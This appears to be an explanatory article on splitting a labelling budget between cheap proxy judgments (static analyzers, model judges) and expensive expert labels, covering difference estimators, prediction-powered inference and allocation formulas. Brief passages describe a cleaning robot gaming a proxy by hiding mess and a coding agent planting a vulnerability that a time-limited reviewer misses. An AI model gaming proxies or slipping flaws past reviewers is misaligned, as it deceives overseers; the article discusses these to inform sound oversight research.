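# How to split a human feedback budget between cheap proxy labels and expensive expert labels

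## What does it mean to split a feedback budget between proxies and experts?

People who build or test an AI system need judgments of its outputs, such as whether a program is safe to run or whether a medical answer could harm a patient. Researchers call these judgments labels. Labels from specialists cost a lot, while labels from crowd workers, automatic checkers or a second AI model acting as a judge cost little but are wrong more often. Splitting a feedback budget means deciding how much of a fixed sum to spend on each kind.

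A security engineer can read an AI-written program and decide whether an attacker could exploit it, but the reading takes time. A static analyzer, a tool that scans source code for suspicious patterns without running it, takes seconds. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares human review with two such tools. Two graduate students working under a faculty expert checked 1,080 programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, each for one particular weakness, and found it in 39% of them. The analyzer CodeQL flagged 20% of the same programs. Another analyzer, Semgrep, flagged 40% but misclassified more than a third of the programs. Its total was close to the reviewers' because its false alarms were about as numerous as the vulnerabilities it missed.

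That kind of luck isn't guaranteed. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran analyzers over working programs from a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, on a benchmark that comes with its own security tests. The analyzers flagged 3.5% of the programs, while 62% failed the security tests.

The same problem arises in medicine, where experts cost more. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade AI-written summaries of patient records. Clinicians took about 600 seconds per summary. OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, and its scores came close to the clinicians' (0.818 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect). *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports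 much less reassuring results for open-weight models on German hospital texts. The most sensitive judge caught 90% of clinical errors and the least sensitive caught 13%. When the task was to pick the better of two discharge summaries, replacing the expert panel with a model changed the winner in 41.7% of cases. The two studies differ in language, model and type of question, so they don't contradict each other, but together they show that it is hard to predict how good a cheap judge will be.

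### Proxy labels, expert labels and their prices

A proxy label is a cheap judgment of an item that may be wrong. An expert label is a costly judgment that the evaluator treats as correct. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) write G for the cheap label and H for the costly one, with prices c_g and c_h. Later formulas here use the same letters. The cost ratio r is the price of a proxy label divided by the price of an expert label, c_g/c_h. A small r means that proxy labels are relatively cheap, but it doesn't account for their errors.

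*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. PYMNTS reports in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade AI models. At $500 an hour, the ten minutes a clinician spends on one summary would cost about $83. If a model judge costs 5 cents per summary, the ratio of proxy cost to expert cost is roughly 0.0006.

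An expert label is the judgment the evaluator would use for every item if cost didn't matter, and it can come from a model instead of a human. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), for example, uses a large OpenAI model as the trusted rater and a small one as the cheap rater. The small model costs about a sixteenth as much, so r is about 0.064.

Treating an expert's judgment as correct is a convention, and sometimes an unreliable one. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to mark the same 50 programs as secure or not. They agreed on 33. One engineer was stricter and passed 17 programs, while the other passed 30. The failure rate for the same sample is therefore 66% or 40%, depending on the engineer, and more labels from either one would not close that gap. A model judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on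 72%, more often than the engineers agreed with each other. Firouzi and Ghafari report far better agreement between their reviewers, probably in part because they asked a narrower question, whether one named weakness was present. An evaluator who wants consistent expert labels does well to decide exactly what to ask the experts before splitting the budget.

### Bias, variance and correlation

An estimate can be wrong in two ways, and spending more affects them very differently. The first is variance, the spread of the estimate over repeated samples. If we drew another 200 programs, the share of bad ones would be a little different. This spread is usually expressed as the standard error, the square root of the variance, which is roughly the typical distance between one sample's estimate and the average estimate over many samples. For a share p estimated from n yes-or-no labels, the standard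 error is √(p(1−p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels.

Bias is the error that remains however many labels one collects. If an analyzer misses a whole class of vulnerabilities, running it on more programs will not correct the error. Model judges have several known biases. Unell and colleagues list preferences for answers in certain positions in the prompt, for longer answers, and for text that the judge itself produced.

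When two systems are compared, bias sometimes cancels because the same error applies to both, but a bias that favours one system remains. In the German audit, when the same two summaries were shown in reversed order, every judge switched its vote toward the model-written one more often than toward the human-written one, with odds between 2.6 and 13.8 to one.

Correlation measures how closely two labels move together over many items, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, a straight-line rule based on the proxy's label is no help in predicting the expert's label, and at 1 such a rule predicts it exactly. A constant error doesn't change the correlation, so a judge that marks every essay one point higher than the expert is biased but still has a correlation of 1 with the expert. That judge would be very useful to anyone who knew about the extra point, because they could subtract it to get the expert's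 mark.

### Where the problem comes from

In AI safety, the problem goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning. One of these, which they named scalable oversight, arises when a designer has a good way to evaluate a system but it is too expensive to use often. Their example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to get, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. But a robot can score well on visible dirt by sweeping the mess under the rug instead of cleaning it up.

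Amodei and colleagues spoke of a "limited oversight budget" and suggested combining a few calls to the true objective with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy. They formalized this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does. In the semi-supervised version, the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The simplest approach is to ignore the episodes where the reward is hidden, but the agent then learns very slowly. The challenge is to learn nearly as fast as if the reward were shown in every episode. As a first experiment, they proposed showing the reward in a random 10% of episodes. They also described an active variant, in which the agent requests the reward where it would be most useful.

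The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This problem is harder because if no human can tell a good answer from a bad one, there are no expert labels to buy, and the question of how to split a budget doesn't arise.

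Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather than Qualitative Problem*, argued for shifting the emphasis back to how expensive oversight is. In the situation he considers more central, a human could understand any one of an AI's actions given enough time, but there are too many actions to spend that long on each. The discussion under his post gives the example of a coding agent that submits a change to a large code base. A reviewer who could study the agent's whole record of work, the tests it added and the surrounding code would eventually find a planted vulnerability, but might miss it with only twenty minutes per change. The practical constraint is then the budget per action. Shlegeris grants that some actions could be so subtle that checking one would consume the entire project's budget, at which point the distinction between too expensive to check and impossible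 to check disappears. He doubts that the first dangerous systems will be that subtle.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) also read the 2016 paper as posing a quantitative problem of how to make good supervision cheaper. They too use the example of insecure code, for which trustworthy labels would be extremely expensive if the flaws in AI-written software look unlike those people already know.

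### Measuring a system and training one

The best split depends on whether the labels will be used for measurement or for training. Measurement means estimating a number, such as the share of answers that are unsafe. Angelopoulos and colleagues study this case, estimating the average expert rating over all outputs as precisely as the budget allows. In training, the goal is a model that behaves well on inputs nobody has labelled yet. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, makes a similar distinction between evaluation, where the expert ratings are the quantity of interest, and active learning, where a program chooses which items people should label and the ratings are used to improve predictions.

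When labels are used to estimate a rate, a false alarm and a missed flaw cancel out, which is how Semgrep came within a point of the human figure. When labels are used to train a model, it learns from each one separately, so a false alarm on one kind of program and a missed flaw in another can both do damage. Cheap labels can still be worth buying for training, since a model may learn the general pattern despite scattered mistakes. Mallen and Belrose, who priced weak labels at a tenth of good ones, found that the best mix changed with the size of the budget.

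A proxy can also lose its value once a system starts working toward it. Lunghi and colleagues fed analyzer alerts back to models while they wrote or repaired code. On one benchmark, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the separate security judge confirmed a significant improvement in only 2. The experiment involved no training, but training toward a proxy label risks the same result.

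### A running example

An evaluator has $20,000 to estimate what share of an AI system's outputs are flawed. An expert label costs $100 and a proxy label costs $1, so the cost ratio r is 0.01, and the evaluator can buy 100 proxy labels for the price of one expert label. At the hourly rates above, $100 pays for 12 to 15 minutes of a specialist's time. A label from a model judge usually costs rather less than $1.

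Unknown to the evaluator, 30% of the outputs are truly flawed. The proxy wrongly flags 8% of all outputs and misses flaws in another 2%. Out of 100 typical outputs:

| | Expert: flawed | Expert: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: flawed | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Proxy: sound | 2 | 62 | 64 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Proxy and expert disagree on 10% of outputs, and their correlation is about 0.78. This is a decent proxy by current standards. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement between a model judge and physicians who rated AI answers to patients' questions about surgery. The errors in that study were not skewed toward favourable or unfavourable verdicts. In the running example they are skewed toward unfavourable ones, so the proxy labels 36% of outputs as flawed instead of 30%. If the 10% had been 5% false alarms and 5% missed flaws, the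 proxy would have disagreed with the expert just as often but had no bias, so the rate of agreement alone does not reveal the bias.

One naive plan is to spend the whole budget on experts, which buys 200 labels and gives a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The estimate is right on average, but a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 36%, which is too wide for many decisions. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 2,100 expert labels, at a cost of $210,000.

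The opposite plan, spending everything on proxies, buys 20,000 labels and gives a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 20,000), or about 0.3 points. The interval runs from 35.3% to 36.7%. It is narrow but excludes the true value, and the evaluator couldn't tell this from the 20,000 labels. Counting bias and variance together, the typical error is about 6 points, which 58 expert labels would match for $5,800.

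If the only choices are to buy all expert labels or all proxy labels, the proxy labels give a more accurate estimate when the budget is below roughly $5,770, despite their bias. With $1,000, for example, an estimate from ten expert labels has a standard error of 14.5 points, while one from a thousand proxy labels is typically off by a little over 6.

Many evaluators buy both kinds of label but make poor use of the expert ones. In the common practice that Kim criticises, they collect some expert ratings, check that the model judge agrees with them often enough, and then rely on the judge alone. Suppose the evaluator here buys 50 expert labels for items that the proxy has also labelled. About 45 of the 50 pairs will match. Reassured by 90% agreement, the evaluator sets the expert labels aside, spends the remaining money on proxy labels and reports 36%. But the five mismatches would typically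 be four false alarms and one missed flaw, an imbalance that points to the proxy's bias and gives a rough idea of its size. Kim proposes keeping the expert ratings in the calculation to correct the proxy's average.

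## How can a few expert labels correct many proxy labels?

To correct the proxy's average, the evaluator labels a large sample of outputs with the proxy, then pays the expert to label a random subset of them. On that subset, the evaluator subtracts the expert's average from the proxy's average, then subtracts this difference from the proxy's average over the large sample. Statisticians call this design double sampling, or two-phase sampling, and call the result a difference estimate.

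In the running example, $20,000 would pay for 2,000 proxy labels and 180 expert labels, which may or may not be the best division. Suppose the proxy flags 720 of the 2,000 outputs, or 36%, and the 180 outputs that the expert also labels turn out like this:

| | Expert: flawed | Expert: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: flawed | 58 | 14 | 72 |
| Proxy: sound | 4 | 104 | 108 |
| Total | 62 | 118 | 180 |

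On these 180 outputs, the proxy's rate is 40.0% and the expert's is 34.4%, so the proxy is 5.6 points too high. Subtracting 5.6 points from 36.0% gives 30.4%, close to the true 30%.

The same calculation also corrects for bad luck in the expert sample. The expert's rate came out at 34.4% because the 180 outputs happen to include more than their share of flawed ones. We can't see this from the expert labels alone, but we can from the proxy labels, because the proxy flagged 40% of the 180 outputs and only 36% of all 2,000. Subtracting those four extra points from the expert's 34.4% gives 30.4% again.

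In symbols, let N be the number of proxy labels and n the number of items that also have an expert label. Write Ḡ_N for the proxy's average over all N items, and Ḡ_n and H̄_n for the proxy's and the expert's averages over the n. Then:

estimate = Ḡ_N − (Ḡ_n − H̄_n)

### Why the proxy's bias drops out

The estimate is right on average however bad the proxy is. With E for the average over all the samples one might have drawn, the proof takes two lines:

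E[estimate] = E[Ḡ_N] − E[Ḡ_n] + E[H̄_n]

= E[G] − E[G] + E[H] = E[H]

The proxy's expected average is the same in the large sample and in the random part of it, so the two averages cancel in expectation, and the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the proxy is. An evaluator could even label each output "flawed" or "not flawed" by tossing a coin, and the estimate would still be unbiased, though needlessly noisy.

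The proof requires that the n items be drawn at random and that the evaluator choose the proxy without looking at their expert labels. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) assumes for this reason that the predictive model was trained independently of the sample. If a team rewrites a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 180 expert labels, the judge's error on those 180 outputs will understate its error on the rest.

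Removing bias matters a great deal when ranking several systems. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can exactly reverse a ranking. This can happen when models answer yes-or-no questions and are right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes where it is wrong. If the judge is 80% accurate, a model with 85% accuracy agrees with it on 95% of questions, while a model with 95% accuracy agrees on only 85%, so the better model gets the lower score. Because the judge's bias differs between models here, expert labels on one model's answers can't correct another model's score, and each model needs expert labels on its own answers.

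### How precise is the estimate?

Imagine that the expert had labelled all N items. The estimate would simply be the expert's average H̄_N, with variance Var(H)/N. The actual estimate differs from that ideal because the evaluator knows the gap between expert and proxy, H − G, for only n of the N items. Averaging a random n out of N gaps instead of all of them adds a variance of Var(H − G) × (1/n − 1/N). This extra error is zero on average whichever N items are in the large sample, so it is uncorrelated with the first part and the two variances add up:

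Var(estimate) = Var(H)/N + Var(H − G) × (1/n − 1/N)

Kim splits the variance the same way, into the variance that N human ratings would have given and a penalty for replacing some of those ratings with model ratings.

In the running example, Var(H) is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The gap H − G is −1 for the 8% of outputs that are false alarms, +1 for the 2% that are missed flaws, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, less than half of Var(H). The formula gives the estimate a variance of 0.000105 + 0.000487 = 0.000592, so the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if the whole budget is spent on experts. Over four fifths of the estimate's variance comes from the second term, which depends mostly on the number of expert labels.

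With the coin as the proxy, the correction still removes the bias but adds the coin's noise to the estimate. A fair coin has a variance of 0.25 and no relation to the expert's label, so Var(H − G) rises to 0.46 and the standard error to 4.9 points. The 180 expert labels alone would have given a standard error of 3.4 points.

### How much weight should the proxy get?

The remedy is to multiply every proxy label by a number λ, the tuning weight, before making the correction:

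estimate = H̄_n + λ(Ḡ_N − Ḡ_n)

At λ = 1 this is the difference estimate, and at λ = 0 it is the expert's average with the proxy left out. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because Ḡ_N and Ḡ_n have the same expected value. Only the variance changes, with H − λG taking the place of H − G:

Var(H − λG) = Var(H) − 2λCov(H,G) + λ²Var(G)

Here Cov(H,G) is the covariance, the average product of the two labels' deviations from their means. The expression is a parabola in λ, and setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

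λ = Cov(H,G)/Var(G)

With this λ, Var(H − λG) equals Var(H)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and expert. Putting that into the variance formula and collecting terms gives:

Var(estimate) = Var(H)(1 − ρ²)/n + Var(H)ρ²/N

The proxy labels explain a fraction ρ² of the variance in the expert's labels. The estimate averages that part over all N items and the rest over only the n items the expert labeled. If the correlation were perfect, 180 expert labels would be as good as 2,000, but the proxy labels make no difference when it is zero.

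For yes-or-no labels, λ is the rate at which the expert finds flaws in outputs the proxy flags, minus the rate in outputs it passes. In the running example, the expert would find flaws in 28 of every 36 flagged outputs (78%) and 2 of every 64 passed outputs (3%), so λ is about 0.75. One extra flagged output in a sample is therefore evidence of about three quarters of an extra flaw, and the plain difference estimate overcorrects by counting it as a whole one. Since ρ² is about 0.61, the tuned standard error is 2.3 points, only slightly below the plain estimate's 2.4 because 0.75 is fairly close to 1. If the best λ is below one half, the plain difference estimate does worse than the expert labels alone.

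The evaluator has to estimate λ from the items that have both labels. In the sample of 180, the expert confirmed 58 of the 72 flagged outputs and found flaws in 4 of the 108 others, so the estimated λ is 80.6% − 3.7%, or 0.77. The tuned estimate is 34.4 − 0.77 × 4.0, or 31.4%. In this sample it is further from the true 30% than the untuned 30.4%, but tuning reduces the typical error over many samples. Estimating λ from the same labels also adds a slight bias that shrinks as n grows, and with only a few dozen expert labels the estimate of λ can be far off.

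In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) proposed this kind of tuning for prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines a model's predictions with a small set of trusted labels. They tested it on simulated data with 10,000 unlabelled items, where the predictions were the true values plus noise. With little noise, tuned PPI performed like plain PPI, and with a lot of noise it performed much like the trusted labels alone. It clearly beat both at the middle setting, where the noise had the same variance as the true values. At that setting Var(H − G) equals Var(H), so plain PPI gains nothing from the predictions, while a λ of about one half cuts the variance nearly in half.

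Their formula, λ = Cov(H,G)/((1 + n/N)Var(G)), has an extra factor of 1 + n/N because their N counts only the items without a trusted label. In the running example, that factor is 1 + 180/1,820, or about 1.10, so λ becomes 0.68 instead of 0.75. The estimate is the same either way, but anyone using published formulas or software has to check which N is meant. The ppi_py package takes the items with and without trusted labels separately and estimates λ from the data unless the user sets it.

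### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and the evaluator calculates the standard error from variances estimated from the data. The sample of 180 gives an estimated standard error of 2.3 points and an interval from 26.8% to 35.9%. Without the proxy, the same 180 expert labels would have given an interval from 27.5% to 41.4%.

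The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. The estimate is built from averages of many independent items, and such averages closely follow that distribution however the individual items are distributed. So when n is large, the interval is trustworthy even if the proxy is poor, though a poor proxy makes it wider.

Using some trusted labels doesn't guarantee a valid interval. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compares PPI with an earlier correction that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. In simulated regression problems, PPI's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The earlier method's intervals did not, because its estimates converge to the wrong quantity. That method works under very strong assumptions, such as the prediction model being the true regression function, but the uncorrected predictions would then give valid intervals too.

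The bootstrap is another way to find the interval. It redraws the data at random, with replacement, many times, recalculates the estimate each time and takes the interval from the spread of the results. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) adapts this to PPI and reports intervals about as wide as those from the formula. Tuning narrowed both kinds. The bootstrap is mainly useful for quantities whose variance is hard to derive by hand.

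### From double sampling to PPI

Survey statisticians worked out most of this long before language models existed. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of their field, credits Jerzy Neyman with laying the foundations of probability sampling in 1934. Neyman showed that large random samples give confidence intervals with a controlled error rate, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". PPI provides a similar guarantee, whatever the unknown properties of the model.

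Neyman introduced double sampling in 1938. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) explains that it was meant for surveys in which some variables are expensive to collect and others are cheap. The surveyor uses the cheap variable to sort a large sample into groups, then measures the expensive one on some members of each group. Epidemiologists do this today when they have demographic records for every patient but can afford a biomarker test for only some. *Two-phase rejective sampling and its asymptotic properties* (2024) points out that cheap variables can help both in choosing which items to measure and in analysing the results. The difference estimate uses them only in the analysis.

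In 1946 Hansen and Hurwitz applied two-phase sampling to people who don't answer questionnaires. Their design contacts everyone by mail, then sends interviewers to a random subset of those who didn't reply. For these people the cheap measurement is missing rather than wrong. The American Community Survey has used this method.

Neyman's cheap variable only had to be related to the expensive one. In 1970 Tenenbein studied a cheap classifier that answers the same yes-or-no question as an exact one but is sometimes wrong, as a model judge is. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tenenbein applied the fallible classifier to a large sample and the exact one to part of it, and worked out the best sizes for both samples given their costs. For yes-or-no labels, Tenenbein's estimate is equivalent to the tuned estimate and has the same variance formula.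 In our example, the proxy flags 36% of outputs, of which 80.6% are truly flawed, and passes the other 64%, of which 3.7% are flawed. Weighting the two flaw rates by those shares gives the same 31.4%.

Ham and colleagues also cite a 1983 warning from Begg and Greenes about medical tests. Doctors tend to verify positive results more often than negative ones, and an analysis that ignores this selection is biased. An evaluator would make the same mistake by sending the expert mostly flagged outputs and then treating them as a random sample.

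In computer simulation, the same method is called a control variate. To estimate the average of a quantity that is slow to compute, people also compute a related quantity whose true average they know. If the related quantity comes out above that average, they lower their estimate in proportion. The best proportion is again Cov(H,G)/Var(G), and the variance of the estimate is then Var(H)(1 − ρ²)/n. Double sampling adds Var(H)ρ²/N because the evaluator has to estimate the proxy's true average from N labels. In 2018 Chaganty and colleagues brought control variates to the evaluation of language systems, with a method that Dorner and colleagues call equivalent to PPI for their own purposes.

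Another line of work started from missing data. If some items were more likely than others to end up in a sample, one can restore the balance by dividing each observation by its probability of selection, as Horvitz and Thompson did in 1952. Robins and colleagues combined this weighting with a prediction for every item in 1994. Their augmented inverse-probability estimator averages the following over all N items:

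G + (δ/π)(H − G)

Here δ is 1 if the item has an expert label and 0 if it doesn't, and π is the item's probability of getting one. If that probability is n/N for every item, the formula reduces to the difference estimate. The formula also allows unequal probabilities, so an evaluator can send harder items to the expert more often.

Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it stays valid if either the prediction model or the selection probabilities are right. Analysts of hospital records often have to guess why some patients lack a test result, so both could be wrong. But an evaluator who draws the expert sample at random knows the selection probabilities exactly. As Kim observes, the estimate is then valid even if the prediction model is wrong.

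PPI, published in 2023, uses the same correction as the older methods but treats the model as a black box, so the analyst needs to know nothing about how the model works or how good it is. PPI also applies the correction to quantities other than averages, such as medians and regression coefficients. In the PPI++ paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the older traditions and show that the augmented estimator of an average, with a black-box model plugged in, corresponds to one particular choice of λ. They argue that survey methods had been limited to simple quantities and had not used machine learning.

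PPI++ added tuning to PPI because inaccurate predictions could make PPI's intervals wider than those from the trusted labels alone. It is also faster. For logistic regression, PPI had to test a grid of candidate values one by one, which is impractical with more than two or three coefficients, whereas PPI++ computes a single estimate and puts error bars around it.

Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe PPI as a continuation of work on missing data, measurement error and survey sampling. The estimator they build on has the same structure for almost any quantity. To get a corrected estimate of the 95th percentile of crop yields, for example, an analyst takes the percentile of the model's predictions for all fields, subtracts the percentile of its predictions for the measured fields, and adds the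 percentile of the measurements themselves. A tuning weight can scale the two prediction-based percentiles, and this weight becomes a matrix when the analyst estimates several quantities at once.

If an evaluator only wants to estimate the share of flawed outputs, PPI++ adds little to Tenenbein's 1970 method, so Tenenbein's results on how large to make each sample still apply.

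## How many expert labels should the budget buy?

At the best split, an extra dollar would lower the variance by the same amount whether it bought expert labels or proxy labels. Otherwise, the evaluator should move money to whichever type of label would lower it more. For the tuned estimate, this principle gives a rule that needs only the cost ratio r and the correlation ρ.

### The square-root rule

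The evaluator wants to make this variance as small as possible:

Var(estimate) = Var(H)(1 − ρ²)/n + Var(H)ρ²/N

The constraint is the budget:

c_h·n + c_g·N = budget

One more expert label costs c_h and lowers the variance by about Var(H)(1 − ρ²)/n². One more proxy label costs c_g and lowers it by about Var(H)ρ²/N². Setting the two reductions per dollar equal, and cancelling Var(H), gives:

(1 − ρ²)/(c_h·n²) = ρ²/(c_g·N²)

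Solving for n/N gives the share of items that the expert should label:

n/N = √(r(1 − ρ²)/ρ²)

The share of items the expert should label doesn't depend on the budget, so an evaluator with twice the money should buy twice as many labels of both kinds. The share varies with the square root of the price ratio, so if proxy labels become 100 times cheaper, it falls only to a tenth of what it was.

In the running example, r is 0.01 and ρ² is about 0.61, so n/N is about 0.08, meaning the expert should label about 8% of the items. A budget of $20,000 then buys about 2,230 proxy labels and 178 expert labels, with 89% of the money going to expert labels. The standard error is 2.27 percentage points. Matching that with expert labels alone would take 406 labels and cost $40,600.

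Other ways of spending the same $20,000 give these standard errors:

| Expert labels | Proxy labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 3.24 |
| 190 | 1,000 | 2.36 |
| 180 | 2,000 | 2.27 |
| 178 | 2,200 | 2.27 |
| 150 | 5,000 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 4.05 |

The 2,000 proxy labels and 180 expert labels used earlier give a variance only 0.15% above the minimum. Small departures from the best split add little variance. If w is the share of the budget that goes to experts and w* is the best share, the variance exceeds its minimum by the fraction (w − w*)²/(w(1 − w)). Spending 75% on experts instead of 89% therefore adds about 10% to the variance, or 5% to the standard error. But with only 50 expert labels, the estimate is worse than if the evaluator had bought no proxy labels at all.

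Many combinations of human and model ratings reach the same precision, so the best choice depends on their prices. Kim gives the example of an investigator who wants the precision of 200 human ratings and has a model judge with a ρ² of 0.70. The investigator could use either 65 human ratings with 2,000 model ratings or 100 human ratings with 400 model ratings. If a model rating costs a hundredth as much as a human one, the first design is cheaper, costing as much as 85 human ratings instead of 104. If it costs a tenth as much, the second is cheaper, at 140 instead of 265. When a model rating costs a hundredth as much, the square-root rule gives a cheaper design than either, with about 69 human ratings and 1,060 model ratings for the price of 80 human ones.

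### When is the proxy worth buying at all?

Putting the best n and N back into the variance formula gives the smallest variance the budget can achieve:

Var(H) × c_h × (√(1 − ρ²) + √(rρ²))²/budget

Spending everything on experts gives Var(H) × c_h/budget. The proxy is therefore worth buying if the squared bracket is below 1, which simplifies to:

ρ² > 4r/(1 + r)²

| Price of a proxy label | Correlation needed to break even |
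|---|---|
| 1/2 of an expert label | 0.94 |
| 1/5 | 0.75 |
| 1/10 | 0.57 |
| 1/20 | 0.43 |
| 1/100 | 0.20 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.06 |

A very cheap proxy can therefore be worth buying even if it correlates weakly with the expert labels, but the gain just above the threshold is tiny. When a proxy label costs a hundredth as much as an expert label, a correlation of 0.3 cuts the variance by 3% and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by 16%.

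The break-even condition needs checking separately because the square-root rule gives a plausible answer even when the proxy is a waste of money. For example, if a proxy label costs a tenth as much as an expert label and the correlation between them is 0.4, the rule sends 72% of items to the expert, and the variance is 9% higher than with expert labels alone.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition of the same square-root form for a different way of correcting a judge. The method uses human labels to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then uses those rates to estimate the true accuracy from the judge's overall acceptance rate. In the paper's experiments, eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even if the judging were free, only 6 of the 56 judge-model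 pairs would have needed fewer human labels than direct checking on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and none would have on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly, yet this method would have needed four times as many human labels as using no judge.

The tuned estimate makes better use of the human labels than Choi and colleagues' method, which uses them only to measure the judge's errors and not as direct evidence of the accuracy being estimated. With the proxy in the running example, and free proxy labels, their method would need 63% as many expert labels as an experts-only design, while the tuned estimate would need 39%. When proxy labels are free and λ is well chosen, the tuned estimate never needs more expert labels than the experts-only design.

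### Random selection without tuning

Angelopoulos and colleagues solve a slightly different problem. Items arrive one at a time, each gets a proxy label, and each goes to the expert with the same probability p. They use the augmented inverse-probability estimator, which divides each expert correction by p, without a tuning weight. Their Proposition 1 gives the best p:

p = √(r × MSE/(Var(H) − MSE)) if MSE < Var(H)/(1 + r), and p = 1 otherwise

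MSE is the mean squared error E[(H − G)²], the average squared gap between expert and proxy. The formula is the square-root rule with MSE/Var(H) in place of 1 − ρ². (They also derive a rule in which p varies from item to item.)

The mean squared error equals Var(H − G) plus the square of the proxy's bias. The bias therefore makes this estimate noisier, unlike in double sampling with a fixed n, because the number of items the expert labels is random. For example, suppose the judge marks each of 1,000 essays one point too high, and p is 0.1. If exactly 100 essays go to the expert, the corrections lower the average by one point, which is the right amount. If 110 happen to go to the expert, the corrections lower it by 1.1 points. With a fixed n, the evaluator divides by the actual number of expert labels, so the correction is always exactly one point.

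In the running example, the proxy is wrong on 10% of items, so the MSE is 0.10. The formula gives a p of about 0.095, or roughly 1,900 proxy labels and 181 expert labels. The standard error is 2.47 points instead of 2.27. Most of that increase comes from leaving out the tuning weight, since a bias of six points adds only 0.0036 to the MSE.

A larger bias can make the formula useless. The essay judge has an MSE of 1, so if the variance of the expert's marks is 1 or less, Proposition 1 would have the expert mark every essay, even though the judge's scores correlate perfectly with the expert's marks. In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues reduce this problem by first adjusting the proxy's scores to match some expert labels and by tuning λ at the end.

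The condition for p = 1 also differs from the break-even condition because it compares the best mixture with buying both an expert label and a proxy label for every item. At a cost ratio of 0.1, Proposition 1 gives a mixture whenever the MSE is below 91% of Var(H), but a mixture beats buying expert labels alone only when the MSE is below 67% of Var(H).

### Planning when the correlation is unknown

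All these formulas need ρ or the MSE, which the evaluator can't know before seeing some expert labels. A rough guess is enough to choose the split. Suppose the evaluator in the running example guesses a correlation of 0.6 when it is actually 0.78. The rule then gives 186 expert labels and about 1,400 proxy labels. A guess of 0.9 gives 166 expert labels and about 3,400 proxy labels. Either mistake adds less than 3% to the variance and leaves the standard error at 2.3 points.

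The size of the whole budget depends much more on ρ. Researchers choose the budget using power analysis, which calculates how much data a study needs for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose a system is acceptable if no more than 25% of its outputs are flawed, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a violation if the true rate is 30%, using a test at the usual 5% significance level. The standard error must then be at most the five-point difference divided by 2.8, or about 1.8 points. Without the proxy, the evaluator would need about 660 expert labels, which would cost $66,000. With the proxy, 288 expert labels and 3,620 proxy labels are enough, and they cost about $32,400.

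If the evaluator had planned for a correlation of 0.9, the same calculation would have given a budget of only $18,200. Because the actual correlation was 0.78, that budget would have left about a 55% chance of detecting the violation instead of 80%. When the correlation is uncertain, planning with a low value of ρ is safer.

Sometimes the number of items is fixed in advance, as in a clinical study that has already enrolled its patients, and the only question is how many an expert has to label. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for this case and a rule of thumb. If the pool of items is much larger than the expert sample, the proxy reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about ρ², so a ρ² of 0.5 roughly halves it. When the pool is smaller, its size matters too, though less as it grows. For a study that would need 100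 human ratings without a proxy, Kim calculates that doubling the pool from 200 to 400 items lowers the requirement from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1.

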